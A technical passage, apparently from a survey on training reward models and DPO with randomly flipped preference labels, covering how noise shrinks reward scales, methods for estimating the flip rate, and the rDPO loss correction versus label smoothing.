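In experiments, accuracy falls even when the flip rate is below the theorem's limit. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the limit is 90 percent, but Novello and Tonello report that the accuracy of cross-entropy falls from 86.3 percent with 20 percent flips to 59.3 percent with 80 percent. The same happens with pairs. Nishimori and colleagues trained a reward model on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit has the higher reward. With the logistic loss and no flips, the model picked the larger digit in 89.8 percent of test pairs. This fell to 73.9 percent at ε = 0.2 and 58.3 percent at ε = 0.4.

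Part of the explanation is memorization. The theorem describes the optimum with unlimited data, where each pair appears many times with a mixture of right and wrong labels. In a real dataset most pairs appear once, with a label that is either right or wrong. A network learns the mixture only if it pools similar pairs, and a large network trained for long enough can fit each label separately. The digit model trained for 100 epochs, which is long enough. The logistic loss also encourages memorization. If a model has learned the right rule and gives a pair a margin of 3 in favor of the true winner, the loss has a slope of magnitude 0.95 for a flipped label and 0.05 for a correct one, so one wrong label outweighs about 20 correct ones at that margin.

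Limited models also contribute, because a network that cannot represent the recorded probabilities has to trade errors on some pairs against errors on others, as the reward model did with the four responses. For some restricted model classes, minimizing a convex loss such as the logistic loss on flipped labels can even produce a classifier no better than guessing, as proved in the section on symmetric losses.

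The wrong scale also harms language models. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, with a share of the labels flipped at random. It measured how often the DPO policy ordered clean test pairs correctly, and how often a separate reward model preferred the policy's responses to those of a policy trained with DPO for two epochs on clean labels. On the second measure, a score of 50 means equal quality.

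| Labels flipped | Accuracy, one epoch | Win rate, one epoch | Accuracy, two epochs | Win rate, two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.7 | 37.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| 10% | 65.5 | 33.6 | 65.5 | 45.9 |
| 20% | 65.7 | 30.1 | 64.8 | 41.7 |
| 30% | 65.9 | 26.4 | 65.3 | 34.5 |

After one epoch, flipping 30 percent of the labels left preference accuracy no worse, and possibly slightly better, but cut the win rate by 11 points. After two epochs, the flips lowered accuracy by about one point and the win rate by 15. Preference accuracy alone would therefore have greatly understated the effect of the noise.

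A policy that ranks responses correctly but has moved too little from the reference would produce this pattern. At the start of DPO, every margin is zero and every label pulls with a slope of one half. If 30 percent of the labels are flipped, they cancel another 30 percent, leaving 40 percent of the pull that clean labels would give. The label smoothing results support this explanation. Smoothing treats the recorded winner as winning with a probability below 1, which shrinks the margins further. In the same experiment, it lowered the win rate at 30 percent flips from 34.5 to 29.9, while accuracy stayed among the highest of any method. All the runs used β = 0.01, so they do not show whether a different β would have recovered the lost quality.

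*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2026) studies how the performance of DPO, IPO and SLiC on new data decays as the noise rate rises. In its analysis, the decay depends on the distribution of the preference data and the number of samples, neither of which enters the formula for q.

### When flips change only the length

In one setting, we can separate the error in scale from the error in order exactly. Suppose the reward is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of a response's features. Let x be the difference between the features of a and b, and let θ* be the vector of true weights. The direction of θ* determines the order of every pair, and its length determines how strong the preferences are.

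*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* cites Brillinger (1982) and Li and Duan (1989) to show that if x has a Gaussian distribution that looks the same in every direction, random flips shorten the fitted logistic weight vector but don't bias its direction. The argument uses a reflection. Any candidate weights θ can be split into a part along θ* and a part perpendicular to it. The recorded label depends on x only through θ*·x, so reversing the perpendicular part gives weights with the same risk. Averaging the two candidates cancels the perpendicular parts, and because the logistic loss is convex, the average has a risk no higher than either. The best weights therefore lie along θ*, and they point the same way as θ* because ε is below one half.

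With clean Bradley–Terry labels, the logistic loss finds the right direction for nearly any distribution of x because the model is correct. Flips make the model incorrect, and the loss then finds the right direction only if errors cancel across directions, which requires symmetric features. The features of the four responses were not symmetric, and the fitted reward ranked the responses in the wrong order.

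An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate in a finite sample. The same paper simulated this linear model with 2,000 or 8,000 pairs and flip rates from 10 to 40 percent. The average angle between the fitted and true weights was 0.15 radians with clean labels and 0.38 with flipped ones. The flips made the estimate much noisier but did not tilt it toward any particular wrong direction. For features that are symmetric in every direction, the share of pairs in the wrong order is the angle divided by π, so it rises from about 5 percent to 12 percent.

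The error in length was larger. The distance between the fitted and true weights, relative to the length of the true weights, was 0.16 with clean labels and 0.63 for DPO on flipped ones. The loss proposed by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, which corrects for an assumed flip rate, reduced this distance to 0.41 but left the angle at 0.38, so it corrected part of the scale without improving the order. The simulation chose the assumed rate by testing several values on a validation set with clean labels, which few developers have.

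## Estimating the flip rate

Many corrections for flipped labels need a value for the flip rate ε, which the dataset does not contain. Suppose annotators chose response a over b in 74 percent of comparisons. If p is the clean probability that a wins, the observed rate is q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p. A rate of 0.74 fits p = 0.9 with ε = 0.2, p = 0.74 with ε = 0, and p = 1 with ε = 0.26. Choosing among these requires a further assumption, such as that some pairs have a certain winner or that two annotators err independently. Estimators differ mainly in this assumption, which also determines whether they tend to overestimate or underestimate ε.

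Without such an assumption, the data only set an upper limit on the flip rate. Since p lies between 0 and 1, q lies between ε and 1 − ε, so the flip rate cannot exceed the share of labels that go to the less popular response, which is 0.26 in the example. Liu and Tao (2014) prove this bound for ordinary classification in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*. They argue that some inputs usually reach the bound, so it can serve as an estimate.

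### Pairs that nobody would get wrong

The bound is exact at an anchor point, which is an input whose clean label is certain. For preferences, an anchor is a comparison with an obvious winner, such as a correct answer against gibberish. There p = 1, so every label favoring the gibberish is a flip, and the share of such labels is ε.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, p never quite reaches 1. If the clearest pair in a dataset has clean probability p, the share of labels for its loser is

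1 − q = ε + (1 − 2ε)(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the estimate is too high by 0.05 · (1 − 2ε):

| True ε | Estimate from a pair with p = 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.095 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 |

The error is largest for clean data, where the method estimates a flip rate of 5 percent even though no labels were flipped. To keep the error to at most one percentage point at ε = 0.1, the clearest pair would need p ≥ 0.9875, which corresponds to a reward difference of at least about 4.4.

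When each pair has few labels, estimating the flip rate from the most extreme pair gives a value that is too low. Suppose the true flip rate ε is 0.2 and 100 anchor pairs have ten labels each. About eleven of them will have ten correct labels by luck, so the estimate from the most extreme pair will be zero. It is safer to choose the anchors by their content, before looking at the labels, and pool all 1,000 labels. The standard error is then about 1.3 percentage points.

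Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so a model has to estimate the probability that each response is recorded as preferred. Zhu, Song and Liu (2021), in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, object that the model must predict these probabilities accurately and that the number of anchors, or examples whose true label is certain, limits the precision of the flip-rate estimate. *Beyond Images* (2022) adds that anchors are rare and hard to find when the input features are of lower quality.

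Reward models have two further problems when used to estimate the flip rate. First, a model that has memorized its training labels predicts almost all of them with near certainty, so the estimated flip rate is close to zero. Second, a reward model's log-odds must add up across pairs, so that the log-odds of a over c equal those of a over b plus those of b over c, but the log-odds of flipped labels generally don't. In the earlier example with four responses and ε = 0.2, the fitted rewards put b ahead of d by 1.97, which is a predicted win probability of 0.88. The estimated flip rate from that pair is therefore 0.12 instead of 0.2, and more data would not correct it.

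Blanchard and colleagues use a condition called mutual irreducibility, which is weaker than requiring a pair whose clean winner is certain. It concerns two distributions, one over pairs whose clean winner comes first and one over pairs whose clean winner comes second, and it holds if neither is a mixture that contains some of the other. For pairs in random order, the ratio of the first density to the second at a pair is p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the clean winner comes first. If p never falls below 0.05, this ratio never falls below 0.053, so the first distribution contains a 5.3 percent share of the second and the condition fails. The condition holds if the dataset has pairs whose clean winner is arbitrarily close to certain, even if none is certain.

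If, in addition, most labels are right, in the sense that the two classes' shares of wrong labels sum to less than 1, the recorded data determine the noise exactly. Blanchard and colleagues also prove that any two different recorded distributions have exactly one explanation that meets both conditions, and that it is the one with the most noise. They point out that the noise levels follow from the largest and smallest recorded class probabilities, and they credit Liu and Tao and a 2015 paper by Menon and others with developing this into an estimator. Such an estimator always returns a number, because an explanation that meets both conditions always exists. If the clearest pair is really a 95-to-5 preference, the estimator returns the estimate in the table above and counts the genuine disagreement about that pair as flips.

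### Counting confident disagreements

*Confident Learning* (2019) estimates the flip rates from many fairly clear examples instead of a few certain ones. A model predicts the recorded label of each example, preferably without having trained on that example. The threshold for each class is the average probability the model gives that class among the examples labeled with it. If an example is labeled +1 but the model's probability for −1 reaches the threshold for −1, the example counts as an error. The flip rates are the error counts divided by the number of examples that reach a threshold.

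These counts are exact if the model places every example on the correct side of the thresholds. This assumes that each example has one correct class, but pairs with p near 0.5 have none. Suppose a dataset has no flipped labels and equal numbers of pairs with p = 0.95, 0.8 and 0.6, and the model predicts these probabilities exactly. The threshold is then 0.70. The pairs with p = 0.95 and 0.8 pass it, and 5 and 20 percent of their labels, respectively, favor the less likely winner, so the method estimates a flip rate of 12.5 percent. If we flip 20 percent of the labels, it estimates 27.5 percent.

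Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a software library for confident learning, on five public datasets. They call the share of flagged samples the estimated noise ratio:

| Dataset | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The jump between the third and fourth rows probably comes more from the form of the labels than from careless annotators. The first three datasets rate single responses, and Pan and colleagues' method also predicts a score for one response at a time. The 321,600 samples are twice HH-RLHF's roughly 160,800 training pairs, so they probably labeled each response separately as chosen or rejected. But whether a response was chosen depends on the other response in the pair, so it often can't be predicted from one response alone. A classifier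 that guessed at random would contradict half of the labels, and 47.8 percent is close to that. We should not use the last two figures in the table as flip rates for pairs.

### Agreement among similar pairs

Zhu and colleagues' own method, called HOC (for high-order consensus), needs no certain examples. They assume that an example and its two nearest neighbors, as measured in a network's internal representation, have the same clean label, whatever it is. Any disagreement among the three recorded labels must then come from noise. If π is the share of examples with clean label +1, an example and its nearest neighbor both have the recorded label +1 with probability

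π(1 − ε₊)² + (1 − π)ε₋²,

and all three do so with the same expression in cubes. The method measures how often each pattern of labels occurs and solves for the unknowns. Zhu and colleagues prove that patterns of up to three labels are enough to determine both flip rates and π. For pairs in random order with symmetric flips, π is one half and the rates are equal, so only one equation matters. Two neighbors agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε².

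Neighbors are hard to find in preference data. Two pairs (a, b) and (a′, b′) are neighbors only if a resembles a′ and b resembles b′ in whatever decides the comparison. In a dataset with thousands of different prompts, the closest pair will often have the same topic but a different correct label, and HOC would count the difference as noise. Pan and colleagues included HOC as a baseline on ratings of single responses with injected flips. The resulting reward model had 4 to 11 percent lower squared error than one trained without correction, but this does not show how accurate the estimated flip rates were.

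### Two labels for the same pair

The best neighbor of a pair is the same pair with a second label. Suppose the clean winner is certain and two annotators each flip the label independently with probability ε. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is

A = (1 − ε)² + ε² = 1 − 2ε + 2ε².

Therefore 2A − 1 = (1 − 2ε)², and for ε below one half

ε = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2.

| Agreement | Disagreement | Flip rate |
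|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 10% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 20% | 11% |
| 76% | 24% | 14% |
| 70% | 30% | 18% |
| 60% | 40% | 28% |
| 57% | 43% | 31% |

When errors are rare, the disagreement rate between two annotators is almost twice the flip rate, because either annotator can cause a disagreement. A published noise figure therefore overstates the flip rate if it counts disagreements. Liang and colleagues cite a common noise range of 20 to 40 percent for both human and language-model annotators. If that range describes disagreement, the flip rates are 11 to 28 percent.

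Even these figures may be too high, since people also disagree about close calls. When the winner is uncertain, two annotators agree on a pair with probability q² + (1 − q)². Averaged over pairs, this gives

2A − 1 = (1 − 2ε)² · M, where M is the average of (2p − 1)².

M is 1 only if every winner is certain. For the three kinds of pair above, with p = 0.95, 0.8 and 0.6, M is 0.40. If the true flip rate were 10 percent, agreement would be 63 percent and the formula would give an estimate of 25 percent. Even with no flips, agreement would be 70 percent and the estimate would be 18 percent.

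Errors that annotators share lower the estimate instead. If two annotators each err on 20 percent of pairs and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, they disagree on only 16 percent of pairs instead of 32, and the formula gives 8.8 percent. In the extreme case, a deterministic AI judge that labels every pair twice always agrees with itself, so its estimated flip rate would be zero. Two judges built on the same model, or two people who both prefer longer answers, fall between this extreme and full independence. Uneven error rates also lower the estimate. If every pair has a certain winner, and half the pairs have no flips while the other half have a flip rate of 40 percent, the formula gives 14 percent while the true average is 20. The estimate is therefore an upper bound only if errors are independent and equally likely on every pair.

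Annotators can also have different error rates. The equation then becomes 2A − 1 = (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂), and one agreement figure cannot determine two rates. With three annotators there are three agreement figures and three unknowns:

(1 − 2ε₁)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1).

Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 80 percent of pairs, 1 and 3 on 76 percent, and 2 and 3 on 70 percent. Their estimated flip rates are 6, 16 and 21 percent, respectively. A developer can use this method to compare a language-model judge with two human annotators without treating either human as correct.

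With four labels per pair, we can test whether slips alone explain the disagreement between annotators. Suppose two annotators agree on 76 percent of pairs. If every pair has a clear winner and annotators slip 14 percent of the time, four annotators would be unanimous on 54.9 percent of pairs. If nobody slips, but only 52 percent of pairs have an obvious winner and annotators choose at random on the rest, four would be unanimous on 58 percent. With 2,000 pairs labeled four times, the standard error is about 1.1 points, so we could tell these two cases apart. Three labels per pair would not be enough, because with two possible answers the share of unanimous triples is always (3A − 1)/2, where A is the rate at which two annotators agree.

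### Fitting the rate together with the rewards

Without second labels, a developer can treat ε as another parameter and fit it along with the rewards. This can work because rewards add up and flipped log-odds do not. Take three responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2 and ε = 0.2. For each assumed rate ε̂, we can undo the flips and check whether the two neighboring differences sum to the outer one:

| Assumed ε̂ | Sum of the two neighboring differences | Outer difference |
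|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.14 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 1.45 | 1.30 |
| 0.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 2.50 | 3.10 |

Only the true rate makes them equal. But the signal is weak, and we would need about 2,400 labels on each of the three pairs to distinguish ε̂ from 0 at two standard errors.

Small reward differences give almost no information about the flip rate ε. The logistic function is nearly straight around zero, so q − ½ is approximately (1 − 2ε)(r(a) − r(b))/4. Multiplying every reward by 0.6 therefore has nearly the same effect as flipping 20 percent of the labels, and the two are hard to tell apart from the data. With rewards of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, we would need more than five million labels per pair instead of 2,400. Identifying ε requires pairs whose rewards differ enough for the curve to flatten, and the more they differ, the more the pairs resemble anchors.

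Many datasets also have only two responses per prompt, so there is no third comparison to check against. If every response had its own free reward, any ε̂ within Liu and Tao's bound would fit such data perfectly. Any evidence about ε therefore comes from the network sharing parameters across prompts, and that evidence is only as reliable as the network's predictions.

Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, estimate the flip rate ε from held-out preference data. Materials science experts compared pairs of crystals and chose the one with the flatter electronic band, a feature linked to unusual magnetic and superconducting behavior. The training set had 3,504 votes on 2,953 comparisons, and most comparisons had a single vote. The researchers divided the comparisons into five folds, keeping all votes on the same comparison together,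 and fitted a reward model to four folds at a time. They then froze the model and used the held-out fold to fit only ε and a scale that multiplies every reward difference.

They needed a prior on the scale to stop it from growing without limit. If the model orders most held-out pairs correctly, a huge scale makes every prediction certain, so all remaining errors count as flips. They also put a prior with a mean of 0.1 on ε. Their estimate of ε was 5.0 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.8 to 9.2. They computed the interval as if the fitted reward model were exact, so it is probably too narrow.

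The agreement formula gives a rough check. On a separate set of 200 comparisons, two experts agreed 86.5 percent of the time on average, which corresponds to a flip rate of at most 7.3 percent if their errors are independent and equally likely on every comparison. This is consistent with the held-out estimate, although about a fifth of the votes in that set were ties, which the formula ignores.

Estimating the flip rate on held-out pairs matters because a network fits the flipped labels in its training set. On part of their data, Okabe and colleagues estimated a flip rate of 6.8 percent from the training pairs and 30.4 percent from held-out ones. They used a cruder margin from earlier work on diffusion models for that comparison, so neither number is a good estimate of ε, but the gap shows how much memorization can lower the estimate.

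They also tested the estimator on 2,714 comparisons labeled by a formula that measures band flatness, so that the true flip rate was zero until they flipped some labels themselves:

| Flips injected | Estimate, reward difference | Estimate, cruder margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 21.1% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 27.8% | 38.3% |

With the reward difference as the margin, the estimates are useful but rough, and the one at 20 percent is almost 8 points too high. With the cruder margin, they are 18 to 21 points too high throughout. Both columns use the same labels, so the difference comes from the quality of the margins. When the margins put pairs in the wrong order, the estimator counts many of those errors as flips. A weak reward model is therefore likely to produce an estimate that is too high. The test is also easier than real preference data, because the flatness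 formula always gives the same winner and there are no close calls.

A good estimate of the flip rate does not show which labels are flipped. Okabe and colleagues ranked the comparisons by how likely each label was to be flipped and selected as many from the top as the estimated rate implied. At injected rates of 5, 10 and 20 percent, the selected labels were 6.6, 3.4 and 1.9 times as likely to be flipped as a random label, so only 33 to 38 percent of them were wrong.

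### Pairs with a known winner

A developer can estimate the flip rate without a model of the noise by counting errors on gold pairs, whose winners are already known. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for reinforcement learning with GRPO, a training method that scores several answers to a prompt relative to one another. The reward model marks each answer as correct or incorrect, so the paper estimates a false-positive rate and a false-negative rate instead of a flip rate for pairs.

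In the first stage they set aside 20 percent of the data and spoiled half of the correct answers by changing numbers or adding bugs to code. This gave them equal numbers of right and wrong answers, on which they counted the reward model's errors. In the second stage they trained on the remaining prompts and corrected the rewards with the measured rates. The rates varied widely between reward models:

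| Reward model | Task | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | Math | 21.6% | 32.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Math | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Code | 53% | 23.3% |

On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the calibration data had 747 right and 747 wrong answers. The correction depends on 1 minus the sum of the two rates, and El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the error in this quantity is below 0.108 with 95 percent confidence. For the first reward model in the table, 0.108 is 23.5 percent of the quantity. This bound is conservative, and a normal approximation gives about 10 percent instead.

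For pairs, the corresponding quantity is 1 − 2ε. Measuring it to within 10 percent of its value takes about 680 gold pairs at ε = 0.2 and about 9,200 at ε = 0.4, because it shrinks as the noise grows.

Gold pairs can give a biased estimate of the flip rate if their labels are wrong or if they are easier than the rest of the dataset. Spoiled answers may be easier to spot than the mistakes a language model makes on its own, so a false-positive rate measured on them can be too low. Pairing a good response with a deliberately bad one can also make the measured rate too low, if annotators err more often on hard pairs. A developer can avoid this by drawing the gold pairs at random from the dataset and paying experts to label them carefully. But if the experts are wrong 5 percent of the time, a true flip rate of 20 percent will appear as 23 percent, the same error as with the imperfect anchor.

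A trusted formula or reward model can be a poor reference for estimating the flip rate. In the study by Okabe and colleagues, 21 percent of the experts' votes contradicted the flatness formula, about four times the estimated flip rate. In 44 of the 45 pairs of experts, the two disagreed less often than they would have if their errors relative to the formula were independent. Comparisons that are hard for everyone could cause some of this, but simulations of experts who varied only in how difficult they found each comparison explained about half of the gap. The experts apparently shared a criterion that the formula lacks, so a developer who used the formula as the gold standard would have counted their judgment as noise.

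### Tuning on noisy validation data

A developer with no extra labels can also train with several values of ε̂ and keep the one that does best on held-out pairs, even though the labels on some of those pairs are flipped. Accuracy is a weak score for this comparison. Symmetric flips turn a clean accuracy α into ε + (1 − 2ε)α, so the most accurate model still scores highest, but at ε = 0.3 a lead of 2 points shrinks to 0.8. Accuracy also changes little with ε̂, which mostly affects the scale of the rewards.

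The plain logistic loss is a bad choice here because, on recorded labels, it is lowest for a model that predicts q, so it favors the uncorrected model and an ε̂ near zero. If we first convert the model's prediction into a probability for the recorded label, ε̂ + (1 − 2ε̂)σ(z), the loss favors the right rate. This is held-out joint fitting again, and it is just as hard to separate ε from the reward scale.

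Choosing ε̂ by the quality of the final responses is reasonable, but the chosen value is not an estimate of the noise. Like β, ε̂ changes how far the policy moves from the reference, so the best value may be compensating for a poor choice of β.

### Cost and bias compared

The table shows what each method needs and how it tends to fail. The label counts are for estimating ε to within 3 percentage points with 95 percent confidence when the true rate is 20 percent.

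| Method | Cost | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gold pairs | About 680 pairs with known winners | Too low if the pairs are easier than the rest, too high if the gold labels contain errors |
| Repeated labels | About 650 second labels from independent annotators | Too high because of close calls, too low if annotators share errors or flip rates vary between pairs |
| Joint fitting, held out | No labels, but several training runs | Too high if the reward model is weak, unreliable if reward differences are small |
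| Tuning on noisy validation data | No labels, one training run per value of ε̂ | Depends on the score, and may reflect β more than ε |

Repeated labels are usually the best choice, since they take about as many pairs as gold labels and ordinary annotators can supply them instead of experts. The advantage disappears when noise is heavy. At ε = 0.4, two annotators agree only 52 percent of the time, so repeated labels take about 6.5 times as many pairs as gold labels for the same precision.

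A sensible plan might be to collect 650 second labels on randomly chosen pairs and mix a few hundred obvious pairs into the same annotation queue. If errors are more common on hard pairs, the obvious pairs give a rate that is too low. The agreement formula can be off in either direction, because close calls raise its estimate and uneven flip rates lower it. The true average may therefore lie outside the range between the two estimates, and a wide gap between them is a reason not to trust either one alone. If a joint fit gives a rate far above both, the reward model is probably weak. Adding flips to the same dataset may not reveal the problem, because an estimate that is always 20 points too high still rises when flips are added. The test has to start from labels known to be clean, as it did for the crystals.

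## Correcting the loss when the flip rate is known

Once a developer has an estimate of the flip rate ε, the most direct remedy is to change the loss so that the effects of the flips cancel on average. Natarajan and colleagues developed this correction for classifiers in 2013, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues applied it to DPO in 2024 as robust DPO (rDPO). The corrected loss recovers the rewards that clean labels would give if the estimated rate is right and each kind of pair has enough labels. If the model can memorize its training labels, or if the estimated rate is too high, the correction can drive the rewards to extremes.

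### Deriving the corrected loss

Suppose the model gives the clean winner of a pair a margin of z. If the label survives, the recorded margin is z, and if it flips, the recorded margin is −z. We want a new loss ℓ̃ whose average over the two cases equals the original loss ℓ(z). The same must hold for a pair that the model has the wrong way round, where the margin is −z. This gives two equations:

(1 − ε)ℓ̃(z) + εℓ̃(−z) = ℓ(z)

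(1 − ε)ℓ̃(−z) + εℓ̃(z) = ℓ(−z)

Multiply the first by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtract. The terms in ℓ̃(−z) cancel, and the factor in front of ℓ̃(z) is (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε. Therefore

ℓ̃(z) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

With a flip rate of ε = 0.2, the corrected loss weights the recorded label by 1.33 and the opposite label by −0.33. At a margin of 1, the logistic loss is ℓ(1) = 0.313 for the correct label and ℓ(−1) = 1.313 for the opposite one. The corrected loss is therefore (0.8 · 0.313 − 0.2 · 1.313)/0.6 = −0.020 for a correct record and 1.647 for a flipped one. Its expected value is 0.8 · (−0.020) + 0.2 · 1.647 = 0.313, which equals the clean loss.

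The average comes out right at any flip rate below one half, but the two values move further apart as the rate rises:

| Flip rate | Correct record | Flipped record | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.188 | 1.438 | 0.313 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | −0.020 | 1.647 | 0.313 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | −0.437 | 2.063 | 0.313 | 1.15 |
| 0.4 | −1.687 | 3.313 | 0.313 | 2.45 |

At ε = 0.4, the standard deviation of a single record's loss is nearly eight times the loss we are trying to measure. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the variance stays bounded when scores are bounded, but they calculate it for the loss without the division by 1 − 2ε. Leaving out the division shrinks the standard deviation and the average by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change.

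Natarajan and colleagues also give a version for two different flip rates, but pairs shown in random order need only one rate. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) extends the method to many classes, under the name backward correction, by multiplying the vector of losses by the inverse of the matrix of flip probabilities. In 2013, Natarajan and colleagues credited Stempfel and Ralaivola with an earlier unbiased version of the hinge loss, from 2009.

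Because the equations hold for every margin, the corrected risk on recorded labels equals the clean risk for every reward function, including those a restricted model can represent. In the earlier example with four responses, the plain logistic loss on flipped labels ranked b above a because no set of rewards fitted all the flipped probabilities. Inverting the log-odds after training cannot fix that ranking. With unlimited data, the true rewards minimize the corrected loss, so a ranks first again.

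### A constant extra push

The logistic loss has a special property: ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, because log(1 + e^z) = z + log(1 + e^(−z)). Substituting this into the corrected loss gives

ℓ̃(z) = ℓ(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε).

The correction only subtracts ε/(1 − 2ε) times the margin from the loss. This term is linear, so the corrected loss is convex like the original, and its slope is steeper by the constant ε/(1 − 2ε) everywhere. The constant is 0.125 at ε = 0.1, 0.33 at ε = 0.2 and 2 at ε = 0.4. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove the same result as a lemma about rDPO's gradients, where each pair's weight is its DPO weight plus this constant.

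The correction adds the same constant to the pull of correct and flipped records, since nothing in a record shows which kind it is. Flipped records therefore pull harder in the wrong direction than they do under DPO. The correction still works because correct records also pull harder, and there are more of them. Take a pair whose winner is certain, with a margin of 3 in favor of that winner and ε = 0.2. Under the DPO loss, a correct record pulls the margin up with a slope of 0.05 and a flipped one pulls it down with a slope of 0.95. There are four correct records for each flipped one, so the net pull is downward, toward the cap of 1.39. Under the corrected loss, the slopes are 0.38 and 1.29, and four times 0.38 is more than 1.29. The net pull per record is 0.05 upward, the same as with clean labels.

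We can also write the corrected loss as

ℓ̃(z) = ½[ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z)] − z / (2(1 − 2ε)).

The part in brackets is the same whichever response the label favors, so the label matters only through the linear term. *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this split for all losses where ℓ(z) − ℓ(−z) is linear. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the labels affect training only through one vector, the average feature difference between recorded winners and losers. Random flips multiply that vector by 1 − 2ε on average, and the correction divides by the same factor.

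Their experiments suggest that the correction improves accuracy mainly when the two flip rates differ. On eight small public datasets, they compared ordinary training with corrected training that used the true rates. With 20 percent flips in both classes, the correction changed the test error by between −4 and +1 percentage points. With 20 percent in one class and 40 percent in the other, it lowered the error by 6 to 13 points on seven of the eight datasets. Unequal rates move the boundary between the classes, while equal rates mostly affect scale. For pairs shown in random order, the rates are effectively equal, so the correction is likely to improve the size of the rewards more than their order.

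### Smoothing moves the other way

Another common response to noisy preferences is label smoothing, which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues call conservative DPO (cDPO) after a 2023 note by Mitchell. Its loss is (1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z), with a plus sign where rDPO has a minus. For the logistic loss this equals ℓ(z) + εz, so smoothing reduces the upward push on z by ε for every pair. If a clean probability is 0.9 and 20 percent of labels flip, DPO learns log-odds of 1.05 instead of 2.20, and cDPO with ε = 0.2 shrinks them again, to 0.59.

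Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, put both methods on one scale. Smoothing at rate r gives the recorded label a weight of 1 − r/2 and the opposite label r/2. Backward correction is smoothing at a negative rate, −2ε/(1 − 2ε), which is −0.67 at ε = 0.2. They prove that if r* is the smoothing rate that would work best on clean labels, the best rate on flipped labels is

r = (r* − 2ε) / (1 − 2ε).

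If clean labels need no smoothing, this is exactly the backward correction. If a little smoothing helps on clean labels, for example r* = 0.2, the best rate is still positive (0.11) at ε = 0.05 but falls to −0.33 at ε = 0.2. Smoothing can therefore help on nearly clean data by reducing overconfidence. The result holds on average over the flips and is less informative about a network given each pair once. For that case, Wei and colleagues recommend training with the plain loss first and switching to negative smoothing later, because networks tend to learn clean, easy examples before they memorize wrong ones.

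### Reward models and other losses

The correction also works outside DPO. If z is the difference between two scores from a reward model, the same formula corrects the reward model's loss. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues use the name rPPO for the pipeline that then trains a policy on this reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for this step. They also apply the formula to the hinge loss of SLiC and the squared loss of IPO, where the consequences differ.

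For the squared loss, the difference ℓ(z) − ℓ(−z) is −4z, so the correction is again a linear term. Completing the square gives

ℓ̃(z) = (z − 1/(1 − 2ε))² + a constant.

Corrected IPO is therefore IPO with a larger target margin, 1.67 instead of 1 at ε = 0.2. Multiplying β by 1 − 2ε has the same effect, so a developer who has already tuned β for IPO gains nothing from the correction.

The hinge loss max(0, 1 − z) is harder to correct because it doesn't stay convex. At ε = 0.2, the corrected version has a slope of −1.33 for margins below −1, −1.67 between −1 and 1, and −0.33 above 1, so the slope decreases at −1. Natarajan and colleagues prove that a convex loss stays convex after correction if it has the same curvature at z and −z, as the logistic and squared losses do. For the hinge loss, they suggest minimizing the largest convex function that lies below the corrected risk, which they say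 is difficult to compute in general. The problem matters most for linear models, since a neural network's loss isn't convex in its parameters anyway.

The method also extends to rankings of several responses. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume that with probability ε a ranking turns into one of the other rankings, all equally likely, and derive an unbiased loss for that case. Real annotators are more likely to swap two adjacent responses than to reverse a whole list, so this noise model is probably less realistic than random flips of pairs.

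### Why the loss has no lower limit

The corrected logistic loss is ℓ(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε), where ℓ(z) ≥ 0 is the clean loss. As z grows, the first term approaches zero and the second decreases without bound. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) notes that correcting a positive loss in this way can make it negative. With unlimited data this is harmless, because the loss on flipped records offsets the gains. With one label per pair, a flexible network can avoid that loss by memorizing every label, including the flipped ones.

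When ε = 0.2 and the winner of each pair is certain, a model that favors the clean winner of every pair by a margin of 10 has an average corrected loss of almost exactly zero. A model that favors the recorded winner of every pair by the same margin is wrong on a fifth of the pairs, yet its average loss is −3.33. Minimizing the corrected loss therefore favors the second model, and increasing its margins to 20 lowers its loss to −6.67.

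We can work out when this happens. If a share s of the labels on a pair favor response a, the average corrected loss is lowest where

σ(z) = (s − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

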